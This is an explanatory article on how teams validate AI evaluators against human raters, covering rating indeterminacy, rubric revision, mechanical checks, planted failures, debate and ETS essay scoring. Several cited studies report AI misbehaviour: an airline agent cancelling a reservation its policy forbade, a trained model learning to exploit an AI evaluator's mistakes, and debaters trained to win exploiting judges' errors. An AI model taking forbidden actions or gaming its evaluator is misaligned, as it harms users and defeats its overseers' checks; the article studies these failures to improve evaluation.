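Sometimes raters notice the same strengths and weaknesses but still give different scores. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini evaluate 12 school science units on nine items of EQuIP, a rubric for science teaching materials. Two science education experts then marked whether they agreed with each score and its written reason. According to ZDNet Korea, which used AI tools to write its article, the experts agreed with 69.6% of the scores and 86.1% of the reasons.

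One model accounts for most of the gap:

| Model | Average score out of 3 | Scores the experts accepted | Suggestions for improvement they accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini | 2.96 | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 77.2% |
| Claude | 2.18 | 37% | 81.3% |

The experts rejected most of Claude's scores but found its suggestions about as good as the other models'. Most likely, Claude identified real weaknesses but took off more points for them than the experts would have. A similar mismatch in scales occurs when grading mathematical proofs. A team can address the mismatch by adding examples of work that deserves each score, which takes much less work than looking for a better model.

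The result doesn't show that Gemini was the best evaluator. The researchers deliberately chose high-quality units, so a model that gave nearly everything full marks would score well even if it couldn't recognise a bad one. The experts also saw each model's reasons before giving their judgments, and it is easier to agree with a plausible explanation than to reach the same view independently.

The experts disagreed with each other too. ZDNet Korea reports a kappa of only about 0.29 between them on the physical science units. In one unit, third-graders built balanced sculptures from everyday materials. One expert gave it 3 points for encouraging inquiry, and the other gave it 1 because it seemed closer to an art activity that didn't explicitly require scientific ideas. Examples of each score might reduce this disagreement, but the rubric may allow both scores.

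### When more than one rating is reasonable

This is rating indeterminacy. Most rating forms conceal it by using forced choice, where the rater must pick one option even if several seem reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice with asking raters for a response set, meaning every option that could reasonably apply.

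Their illustration can be worked through with 100 people who judge whether a comment is toxic. Suppose 20 of them think that only "toxic" is reasonable, 50 think that only "not toxic" is reasonable, and 30 would accept either. If those 30 have to choose, and half of them choose each option, the two forms give different results:

| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forced choice: people who pick the rating | 35 | 65 |
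| Response set: people who consider it reasonable | 50 | 80 |

A majority vote under forced choice produces the label "not toxic" and conceals that half of the people would have accepted "toxic". The forced-choice share is

share choosing "toxic" = share accepting only "toxic" + *t* × share accepting both,

where *t* is the probability that a person who accepts both picks "toxic". Here that is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35. But the same 0.35 would result if 35 people accepted only "toxic", 65 accepted only "not toxic" and nobody accepted both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice ratings can't reveal the response sets unless the form has an option for every combination. On a yes-or-no form, that means adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

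This can lead a team to choose the wrong AI evaluator. Suppose two evaluators each rate the comment many times. Evaluator A has the same response sets as the people, but picks "toxic" whenever it accepts both ratings, so under forced choice it picks "toxic" 50% of the time, against 35% for the people. Evaluator B never accepts both ratings. It accepts only "toxic" 35% of the time and only "not toxic" 65% of the time, so it matches the people's forced-choice rates exactly.

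Suppose a website removes a comment if at least 40% of raters would consider "toxic" a reasonable label. Based on the human raters' response sets, the figure is 50%, so the website should remove the comment. Evaluator A also gives 50% and removes it, while evaluator B gives 35% and leaves it up. A team that tested the evaluators on forced choices would have picked B.

To see how often this happens, Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on 11 rating tasks, such as judging the toxicity of comments or the fluency of summaries. Each model rated every item ten times in each format. The models broke ties very differently. When a model picked the negative rating for a summary's fluency, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted the positive one ranged from about 10% to 53%, depending on the model.

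On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first under forced choice and Mistral Small came seventh. When they were judged against response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about which outputs to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. On the fluency of summaries, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have given the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. This mistake increased the error in that estimate by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one task about whether a sentence follows from another, however, kappa selected the same model as the downstream test.

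The main weakness of these experiments is that no human rater gave a response set. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers assumed various probabilities that someone who had picked the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range of probabilities from the models. The claim that Mistral Small was the best evaluator of toxicity therefore depends on these assumed probabilities. When the assumed probability was below roughly 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of ratings, did nearly as well as the response-set measure.

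The researchers also scored each evaluator on decisions calculated from response sets, which favours a measure based on response sets. They defend this by arguing that whoever uses the ratings should decide how to treat borderline items. A moderator may want to remove everything that could reasonably count as toxic, but a researcher may want to count only the clear cases. Under forced choice, the treatment of these items depends instead on how each rater habitually breaks ties, which isn't recorded. The argument is good even if the size of the effect on real raters is unknown.

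Guerdan and colleagues recommend that teams first try to write instructions that cover borderline items. If that isn't possible, they should collect response sets, although this takes more effort from human raters. A team that already has forced-choice data can collect both kinds of rating on a small subset to estimate how people break ties. In the experiments, about 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets, though the human data was again simulated. The method applies only to scales with separate options, such as 1 to 5, not to continuous scores.

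### Rewriting the rubric

In August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* described a procedure for finding and fixing unclear rules. Policy experts write a moderation policy and label a small set of examples according to it. GPT-4 then reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its choice, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify the wording. They repeat these steps "until we're satisfied with the policy quality", according to the post as quoted by the law firm Foley & Lardner. OpenAI claimed that this cut policy development from months to hours.

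SiliconANGLE (2023) explained that labelling mistakes could show that a company's rules were too vague. But some mistakes came from GPT-4 itself. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reported that well-trained moderators outperformed it in every area tested, though often by a small margin, while lightly trained moderators did about as well as GPT-4. An expert who blamed the wording for every disagreement would therefore have rewritten some rules that were already clear.

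Later work has supported this kind of repair. Beesetty's AI evaluator agreed much more with human raters once it was given the raters' instructions, and human raters agreed more with one another after Nakamura and colleagues rewrote a vague set of instructions. Under Google's 2026 guidance, unstable scores from a single evaluator can indicate an unclear rubric.

A serious objection to this procedure is that a team can rewrite a rubric until the AI evaluator agrees with people and end up measuring something else. Suppose that 36 of the 60 responses that only the AI evaluator failed are correct but leave out a deadline, like the public-service answer described earlier. The team can rule that such omissions are acceptable or that they are failures. If both raters follow the new rule and nothing else changes, the results are:

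| | Original rubric | Omissions are acceptable | Omissions are failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both fail | 40 | 40 | 76 |
| Only the AI evaluator fails | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Only the human fails | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both pass | 880 | 916 | 880 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Failure rate according to the AI evaluator | 10% | 6.4% | 10% |

Both rules raise agreement by the same amount, but the chatbot scores considerably better under the more lenient one. Kappa is higher under the stricter rule only because failures are more common under it. Neither agreement nor kappa measures whether a citizen needs to know the deadline. Someone responsible for the service has to decide that, preferably before seeing how each rule affects the scores.

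Teams should still clarify vague rubrics. If two careful people understand a rule differently, their ratings already measure different things, so any clarification will change what some of those ratings measure. The danger is that a team replaces a quality people care about with one that is easier for a model to detect. For example, a team might replace "the answer is complete" with "the answer has a section on eligibility and a section on deadlines". The AI evaluator and the human would then agree almost perfectly, but both could pass an answer that gives the wrong deadline.

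In their solar case study, Shah, Kakade and Patel wrote an exact rule for deciding whether an AI evaluator had caught an error for the right reason, and an automatic scorer applied it. A person who followed the same written rule agreed with the scorer on only 35 of 50 replies. The scorer was correct under the written rule in all 15 disputes, so they left it unchanged, concluded that the rule was hard to apply by hand, and also reported results under two looser rules. When someone trying to follow a rule departs from it on 30% of cases, the team should ask whether the rule still captures what the team wanted to know, although the person may simply have made 15 mistakes.

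To make this kind of drift easier to notice, the team can have people rate the same responses blind under the old and new wording. The person responsible for the policy can then review every response whose human rating changed. The team can also keep a set of clear passes and failures whose ratings should stay the same under any rewording. The final test needs new responses, because repeatedly revising the wording based on a small set of examples will fit it to those examples.

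The team should also check whether people now agree more with one another, as they did after Nakamura and colleagues' rewrite. If only the AI evaluator's agreement with people has improved, the new wording may have helped the model without making the rule clearer. Beesetty's repair largely avoids the objection, because it changed only the evaluator's prompt, not the instructions to human raters. After any change to the rubric, the team needs to re-rate a sample of older responses before comparing failure rates over time. Otherwise, in the invented example, a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 6.4% could be mistaken for an improvement in the chatbot when only the rule about deadlines had changed.

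## Gathering evidence that comes from neither rating

An AI evaluator and a human rater sometimes still disagree about whether a response passes after the rubric has been made clearer, even though they have the same instructions and material. Asking a third rater adds another opinion of the same kind. A team can often make more progress by looking for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's overall impression, such as an official notice or a record of what an agent did.

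### Splitting the judgement into claims

A pass or fail rating combines several judgements. Suppose the raters disagree about a chatbot's answer on a housing grant. The team can ask whether the income limit is correct, whether the deadline is correct, whether the link opens the application form, and whether an ordinary applicant would understand the answer. Anyone can settle the first three questions by reading the official notice and clicking the link, so a dispute about the income limit can be resolved without relying on anyone's opinion.

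Even partial checking can show which rater is more accurate. In the invented example, the AI evaluator alone failed 60 responses and the human alone failed 20. Let *x* be the number of bad responses among the 60, and *y* the number among the 20. The AI evaluator is more accurate if *x* − *y* exceeds 20. Before any checks, *x* − *y* could be anything from −20 to 60.

Suppose that half of the disputes depend on a fact that someone can look up. The error is present in 26 of the 30 such responses that only the AI evaluator failed, and in 3 of the 10 that only the human failed. Then *x* is between 26 and 56 and *y* is between 3 and 13, so *x* − *y* is between 13 and 53. Eight more checks in the AI evaluator's favour would prove that it is more accurate, even with the other 32 disputes unresolved.

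Splitting a judgement into separate checks can also create false alarms. If a rubric has ten independent checks, each of which wrongly fails 2% of good responses, and any failed check fails the whole response, about 18% of good responses will fail. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had this problem with a rubric for excessive praise. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) explains that any of four triggers could fail a response, and one of them was three phrases of praise close together. The AI evaluator therefore failed warm feedback that also contained specific corrections. In the new version, a response fails only if praise dominates it, and the number of phrases can't fail it alone. A team can split a judgement to find out what the raters dispute without letting every check decide the rating.

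Splitting a judgement into separate questions also shows which part people find hard. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two people answer three questions about each of 120 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers. Cohen's kappa was 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the request correctly and 0.48 on whether it had made the right decision about changing the customer's data. On whether the agent had followed company policy, kappa was only 0.31, even after the raters had met to agree on criteria and rated that question again.

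### Checks that leave no room for opinion

Im's conversations came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail requests with tools that can read and change a database. Im ran 2,160 of these conversations, called episodes, and scored each one in four ways:

- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- An AI evaluator, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and the record of tool calls.
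- The same AI evaluator read these and the company's policy.
- A simple rule compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether a change occurred.

When the AI evaluator rated an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes, mainly because it passed 92.3% of those that the benchmark failed. In one of them, the policy didn't allow the customer to cancel a reservation, but the agent cancelled it anyway. The conversation ended politely, and the AI evaluator passed the episode.

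The 120 episodes that people labelled included 11 forbidden changes of this kind. The AI evaluator passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im then removed a length limit on the transcripts and tried stronger models:

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changes caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
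| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The rule's perfect score on forbidden changes follows from how Im defined them. An episode counted among the 11 if people judged the decision wrong and a change occurred when the task didn't call for one. The rule looks for exactly such changes, so it couldn't have missed any. The middle column is a fairer test. It covers all 53 episodes in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data, and the rule caught 24. In 25 of the 29 it missed, a change was needed, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

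On this broader test, GPT-5.6 Sol caught more than the rule did, but it also marked more of the correct episodes as failures. When given the policy, it marked nearly every episode as a failure, so its catching all 11 forbidden changes is weak evidence of accuracy. The rule and the AI evaluator have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to use both, although Im didn't test a combination. The human labels are also open to question, because Im and a colleague were the two raters. The main results held on the labels that the two had agreed on independently.

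The rule also depends on knowing whether a task calls for a change. The benchmark supplies this, but a live service would have to work it out. Im suggests deciding by request type, which may be too coarse, because an airline can allow one cancellation and forbid another depending on the ticket. A useful live check would have to look up the policy's conditions, and someone would have to write those correctly.

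A check can also go wrong because its input is incomplete. Im tested an AI checker that reviewed changes before the agent made them. In one episode, it rejected a valid change to an order five times, mostly on the grounds that nobody had confirmed the order's status. The database's reply included the status at character 950, but the software had cut the reply off after 800 characters.

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used mechanical checks to settle a much more lopsided dispute. They trained a model to play a customer and find out which of 20 policies a flight-booking agent would break. Programs checked 16 policies, and an AI evaluator helped judge the other four, such as the rule that the agent must get explicit confirmation before booking. Two authors labelled 208 cases under these four policies and agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.985). The AI evaluator agreed with them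 on only 39.6% of cases, and every violation of the confirmation rule that it reported in this sample was false.

Those mistakes also affected training. Under one training method, reported confirmation violations rose from 133 to 302, and a program that checked for the confirmation found that none were real. The model had become better at triggering the AI evaluator's mistake. When programs replaced the AI evaluator on all four policies, the best result fell only from 12 policies broken to 11. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the programs may be too narrow, because a fixed rule can miss a violation that depends on meaning.

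### Planting failures with known answers

Checking disputed responses can't reveal the failures that both raters passed. A team can find out how many failures each rater misses by writing responses with a known fault, mixing them with ordinary ones, and counting how many each rater catches. It should also include some responses it knows are sound, since a rater that marks every response as a failure would catch every planted fault.

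MagicSchool used planted failures to keep its 21 AI evaluators from becoming too lenient. Each evaluator checked for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or a poor response to a student in danger. The evaluators reported far too many failures, 140,000 over six months, and a second AI model disagreed with 94% of them. To correct this, the team ran some evaluators up to five times on the same response and reported a failure only if every run failed it. It also chose a suitable model for each evaluator and reworded many of the rubrics so that only clear and serious problems would fail.

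Any of these changes could have hidden real failures, so the team also wrote 570 responses with severe, unmistakable faults. In one, a student says they can't take any more and asks an academic question, and the chatbot answers only the question. A proposed safety rubric passed this response, so the team rejected the rubric. Rohlfs and colleagues report these results for the final versions:

| | Before | After |
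|---|---:|---:|
| Flags on 2,482 ordinary test responses | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags judged to be real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were real) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Planted failures caught, range across evaluators | 73.3–100% | 100% |

Fewer false alarms make the flags more useful to the analysts who review them, but the exact gain is uncertain. People reviewed all 88 later flags by hand, while fixed rules dismissed some of the 4,002 earlier ones. The number of real failures found rose from 24 to 43, perhaps because the team had made some rubrics stricter about priority failures, but the fixed rules may also have dismissed real failures the first time. The paper is also inconsistent about 20 later flags from the evaluator for incomplete answers, which the main text counts as false alarms and a note to the results counts as real. If the note is right, precision would be about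 72%. The team also tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 responses, so the evaluators may do worse on new ones.

The perfect score on planted failures is weak evidence of how the evaluators handle disputed items, because the team dropped any planted case that people considered borderline or on which people and AI evaluators disagreed. Some evaluators also had few cases, and one that catches 12 out of 12 could still have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

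This affects estimates of how many failures exist. In the invented example, the AI evaluator failed 100 of the 1,000 responses, so a catch rate of at least 80% meant that at most 125 were truly bad. A catch rate of 100% would lower that maximum to 100. But if the team had measured that rate on obvious planted failures, and the evaluator caught only half of the real ones, as many as 200 responses could be bad.

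Planted failures can be subtle, however. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study of AI-written code reviews, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They asked the contractors to confirm that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs harder to find, but they weren't typical of ChatGPT's mistakes. To estimate the failure rate in real use, a team needs planted faults that resemble real ones in both kind and difficulty.

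### Comparing scores with outside outcomes

When two ratings of a forecast conflict, a team can check which was closer once the outcome is known. It can also check whether a rater's scores correlate with something the rater never saw.

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, used this approach long before modern AI evaluators existed. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) studied e-rater, a program that learned to predict human scores from features such as sentence structure and vocabulary. E-rater looked much worse than a person when judged by agreement, matching a human reader's score exactly 48% of the time, while two human readers matched each other 68% of the time.

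The researchers then compared the scores with nine other indicators of the students' writing skill. The table shows the correlations for five of them and the median for all nine. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

| Outside indicator | One human | Two humans | E-rater | One human and e-rater |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Essay readers' grades for coursework | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
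| Grades in courses with much writing | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Students' comparison of themselves with peers | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Professors' grades for coursework | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Writing accomplishments, such as publications | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Median of all nine indicators | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

E-rater often gave a different score from a human reader, but its scores were nearly as closely related to the outside indicators as the reader's were. One human reader combined with e-rater did about as well as two human readers. Agreement rates alone couldn't have shown this, and they could also have been misleadingly high, because people and programs may give higher scores for the same irrelevant quality. Powers and colleagues give the example of essay length, which strongly influenced some early scoring programs and was also related to human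 scores.

The correlations are small, partly because the indicators are poor measures of writing skill. When students compared themselves with their peers on two occasions, their answers correlated at only 0.19. The indicator that favoured human readers most may also have been biased towards them, since it was coursework graded by trained essay readers. Those grades correlated more strongly with two human readers' scores than with e-rater's, by 0.14. For professors' grades on the same coursework, the difference was only 0.04 and not statistically significant. The difference may be smaller because professors grade less consistently, but an outside indicator should still be independent of both raters.

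A correlation also can't settle a dispute about one essay, because it describes how scores and outcomes vary together across many students. It can't reveal a rater who is too harsh on everyone either, because subtracting a point from every score leaves it unchanged.

A team could make a similar comparison for the invented chatbot by recording whether users return with the same question. Suppose 5% return after responses that both raters passed and 40% after responses that both failed. Another 60 users got responses that only the AI evaluator failed, and 15 of them (25%) return. If users return at the 5% rate after good responses and the 40% rate after bad ones, about 34 of the 60 responses were bad. With so few cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 55 because of chance alone. The estimate also assumes that users return as often after bad responses the raters disagreed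 on as after those both failed. They may not, because a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask again.

### Using critiques and debate to find checkable claims

For many disputed responses, it is hard to know what to check. A model can help by writing a critique that quotes part of a response and explains what is wrong with it. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to do this for code, reviewed a program that was supposed to open files only in a permitted folder. The program checked only whether the file's path began with the folder's name, and CriticGPT pointed out that another folder with a name that began the same way would pass. A programmer can test this by creating such a folder, without having to decide how much to trust CriticGPT.

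McAleese and colleagues found that both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but this is weaker evidence because it also relies on ratings. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones, presumably because they rejected some of its comments.

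In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Each model is meant to expose the other's false claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which debates helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer directly.

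Results since then have been mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while advice from a single model lowered it by 1.3. Carro and colleagues tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but there were only two possible answers, so people still did only modestly better than chance. When several people read the debate and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

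Debate was less dependable when the judge was an AI model. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could have been due to chance. But in the COVID-19 study, AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% after debates, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. A team can't assume that debate will help an AI evaluator because it helped people, or that it will help two AI evaluators equally.

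The advantage over a single adviser also depends on what the adviser does. Carro and colleagues had their adviser argue for each answer in separate runs, so it defended the wrong answer half the time. A team with a disputed rating would more naturally ask a strong model for its honest view. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared other forms of assistance with this simpler approach in two studies and found no overall advantage. It also reports that no published test was known to show an oversight method helping human judges more than an ordinary conversation with a leading model.

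Arguments are most likely to mislead when the judge can't check them. A debater can quote a real sentence out of context, and a critic can describe an invented bug in convincing detail. Confirmation bias may also lead people to accept weak arguments for an answer they already favour. Discussion between judges can make them less accurate. In Carro and colleagues' groups of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

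Debate is also unlikely to help if the debaters know no more than the judge, and much more capable debaters may be better at hiding mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which four kinds of oversight, including debate, all succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment in which training debaters to win improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes.

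When a rating is disputed, a debate between models is safer as a search for evidence than as a contest. One model argues that the response should fail and another that it should pass, and each must support its case with a quotation, a source or a test that someone can run. A person or program checks those claims before anyone reconsiders the rating. If every claim checks out and the raters still disagree, the dispute is probably about how much a known fault matters, so more arguments about the facts won't settle it.

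## Settling a disputed item by adjudication

When raters still disagree even though the facts are clear, or when nobody can check the facts in time, the team needs a rule for deciding which rating to use. In adjudication, another person, panel or model judges the disputed item, and the team uses that judgment as the reference label. This label can be wrong in the same ways as the ratings it replaces.

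### Choices to make before the first dispute

With pass-or-fail ratings, any disagreement can trigger adjudication. A team that skips adjudication still needs a rule for counting the disagreements. In the invented example, both raters failed 40 of the chatbot's 1,000 responses, the AI evaluator alone failed another 60, and the human alone failed another 20. The chatbot has 120 failures if one "fail" rating is enough and 40 if it takes two, so the choice of rule can triple the reported failure rate. An adjudicator who settles the 80 disputed responses can arrive at any total from 40 to 120.

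On longer scales, the team also has to decide how large a gap triggers a review. A small gap is usually harmless unless one grade passes and the other fails. If a proof needs 6 points out of 7 to pass, grades of 5 and 6 lead to opposite decisions, while grades of 1 and 5 both mean that the proof fails.

The right adjudicator depends on the cause of the dispute. A medical specialist can find an error that a crowdworker missed, but has no special authority over whether a customer-service bot should offer refunds. Another crowdworker mostly adds one more vote. A stronger model is cheap and fast, but it may make the same mistakes as the AI evaluator.

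The team then has to decide whether the adjudicator sees the earlier ratings and reasons or works blind. An adjudicator who sees them may notice a false sentence they would otherwise have missed, but may also just adopt the more persuasive explanation.

The final label can be one of the two ratings, their average, or whatever the raters agree on after discussion. Averaging works well when each score is a noisy measurement of the same quality, because random errors partly cancel, but it works badly when the raters hold different views. For example, one science expert scored the balanced-sculpture unit 3 and the other scored it 1, so an average of 2 would describe neither opinion. Discussion can bring out a fact that one rater overlooked, but raters may also give in to whoever is more confident.

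Fewer than a third of 284 papers on evaluating long-form text explained how the researchers had resolved disagreements, according to an analysis cited in Tallam's article in the Hindustan Times.

### How ETS checks essay scores

ETS was settling conflicts between people and a machine long before chatbots became common. According to the test-preparation company PowerScore, in 2008 it began to use its essay-scoring program, e-rater, as a check on human scores in the GRE's writing section. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE*, describe the rule, which ETS calls check scoring:

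1. One person and e-rater each score the essay.
2. If the two scores are close, the human score stands.
3. If they aren't, a second person scores the essay, and ETS averages the two human scores.
4. If the two people differ by more than a point, another person scores the essay.

PowerScore reports that "close" meant a gap of less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 6. If a person gives an essay 4 and e-rater gives it 4.3, the essay gets 4. If e-rater gives it 5.1 instead, a second person reads it, and if that person gives it 5, the essay gets 4.5. E-rater's score determines which essays get a second human reader but doesn't count toward the final score.

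Sending fewer essays to a second reader saves a lot of work. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) reports that more than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012 and wrote over 1.3 million essays. Sending another 1% of those essays to a second reader would have added about 13,000 readings.

Check scoring also limits the damage when the program fails badly. Zhang describes an experiment in which an early version of e-rater gave its highest score to a very long essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times, while human readers gave it the lowest. Under check scoring, the essay would go to a second person because of that gap, and e-rater's score would have no further effect. But the rule doesn't help when the person and the program misjudge an essay in the same way, because there is no gap between their scores.

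A biased program can bring the final scores closer to all-human scoring. Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, deliberately biased the scoring model to simulate what would happen if ETS had trained it on weaker test-takers. The need for adjudication rose by 5% to 8%, but the final writing scores agreed better with scores from people alone, probably because more essays got a second human reading. Good final scores under check scoring are therefore weak evidence that the program itself scores well.

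### From checking scores to averaging them

The alternative is contributory scoring, in which the program's score counts towards the result. Zhang explains that a testing company can weight human and machine scores equally or favour one of them, and that it still calls in more people when the two scores differ too much. ETS was already scoring the essays in its English test, the TOEFL iBT, this way in 2013. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) compared six ways of calculating scores on six samples of GRE essays, and argued for the same change to that test in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*.

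With equal weights and a limit of half a point, the two rules treat three invented essays as follows:

| First person | E-rater | Second person | Check scoring | Contributory scoring |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 4.3 | not needed | 4 | 4.15 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging the human and machine scores gives a different result from check scoring only when the two scores roughly agree. The argument for averaging is that check scoring discards useful information. Powers and colleagues found that combined scores from one reader and e-rater were about as closely related to outside indicators of writing skill as scores from two readers. Zhang adds that a machine score could reduce the effect of inconsistent human scoring.

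The argument against it is that any bias in the program now affects the scores of ordinary essays. With these weights and this limit, e-rater can move an essay's score by just under a quarter of a point, which is small for one essay but matters if the program moves a whole group's scores in the same direction.

*Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports notable differences between average e-rater and human scores for certain demographic groups on an earlier version of the GRE. Check scoring prevented those differences from harming anyone's reported score. Suppose that e-rater scores one group's essays 0.4 points lower than people do, and that every gap is below the limit. Check scoring would report the human scores unchanged, while averaging would lower them by 0.2 points. Because the GRE reports writing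 scores in half-point steps, averaging would make some test-takers lose half a point and others nothing.

Ramineni and Williamson found that human readers seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features of the text. They treated this difference as a possible weakness of e-rater, the human scoring or both. Check scoring protects test-takers from e-rater's bias but leaves any bias in the human scores in place.

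PowerScore wrote that, as of 2015, e-rater had never assigned an official GRE writing score, but ETS now appears to average e-rater's score with a human's in some cases. According to PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, test-takers get the average of the human and e-rater scores if the two closely agree, and the average of two human scores otherwise. Magoosh's *Who grades the GRE essays?* also describes a second human score replacing e-rater's after a disagreement. Both test-preparation guides are undated and describe a test with two essays, so some details may be old. College Ave's *How is the GRE Scored?* (2026) confirms that ETS still used both human review and e-rater in July 2026.

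### Is it fair if only some test-takers get a second look?

In *The Quest for Consistency*, Corey Palermo of the testing company Measurement Incorporated objects to resolving only some scores. In many US state tests, a second rater scores just 10–20% of the answers, mainly to measure consistency. Palermo imagines two students, Casey and Leila, who write equally good answers. Two raters give Casey's answer 0 and 1, and a supervisor settles on 1. Leila's answer gets only one rating, a 0, which becomes her final score.

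A second look can also hurt the student. If Casey's first rating had been 1, the supervisor could have lowered it to 0. Whatever the outcome, the process is unfair because Casey's score was decided more carefully than Leila's. Palermo suggests either scoring every answer twice and resolving every conflict, or adjusting the scores statistically for differences between raters. Another option is to rescore the answers most likely to have wrong scores, such as those scored by raters who did badly on answers that experts had already scored.

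The objection applies less strongly to ETS, because e-rater checks every GRE essay and the same rule decides which ones get another reader. Still, if the first reader and e-rater both mark an essay too low, the test-taker gets no correction. Groups whose essays e-rater and human readers often score differently will also get more second readings than other groups. The same problem can arise when a team compares two chatbots. If it adjudicates only the disputes about its own model, the competitor's model doesn't get the same chance of correction.

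### When people see the AI evaluator's reasons

ETS's second reader adds a separate human score. In AI evaluation, the person who settles a dispute often sees the model's judgment and is sometimes the original rater.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which helped make AI evaluators popular, provides an early example. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, chose the better of two chatbot answers. When someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

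Zheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's judgements may help people make better ones. People found these judgements persuasive, but nobody checked whether their new choices were better. There was also no comparison group that saw an equally fluent argument for a wrong choice. GPT-4 could write arguments for either side. In one example from the paper, it preferred the first of two answers about business etiquette in Japan on the grounds that it was more detailed. When the researchers swapped the answers, GPT-4 preferred the other one for the same reason. To guard against this effect of order, the researchers had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders for the main results.

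The gap between the two percentages shows that in at least 41% of cases, people called the opposing judgement reasonable but kept their own. Many of those disputes probably had no single right answer, and forcing the person to pick a side would have hidden that.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries from two existing datasets for hallucinations, meaning claims that the source article doesn't support. Each model had to quote the first unsupported phrase it found and explain the problem. Two authors then re-evaluated 141 summaries on which the two models and the dataset's human label didn't all agree. They worked separately at first, but both saw the human label and the models' answers, including the explanations.

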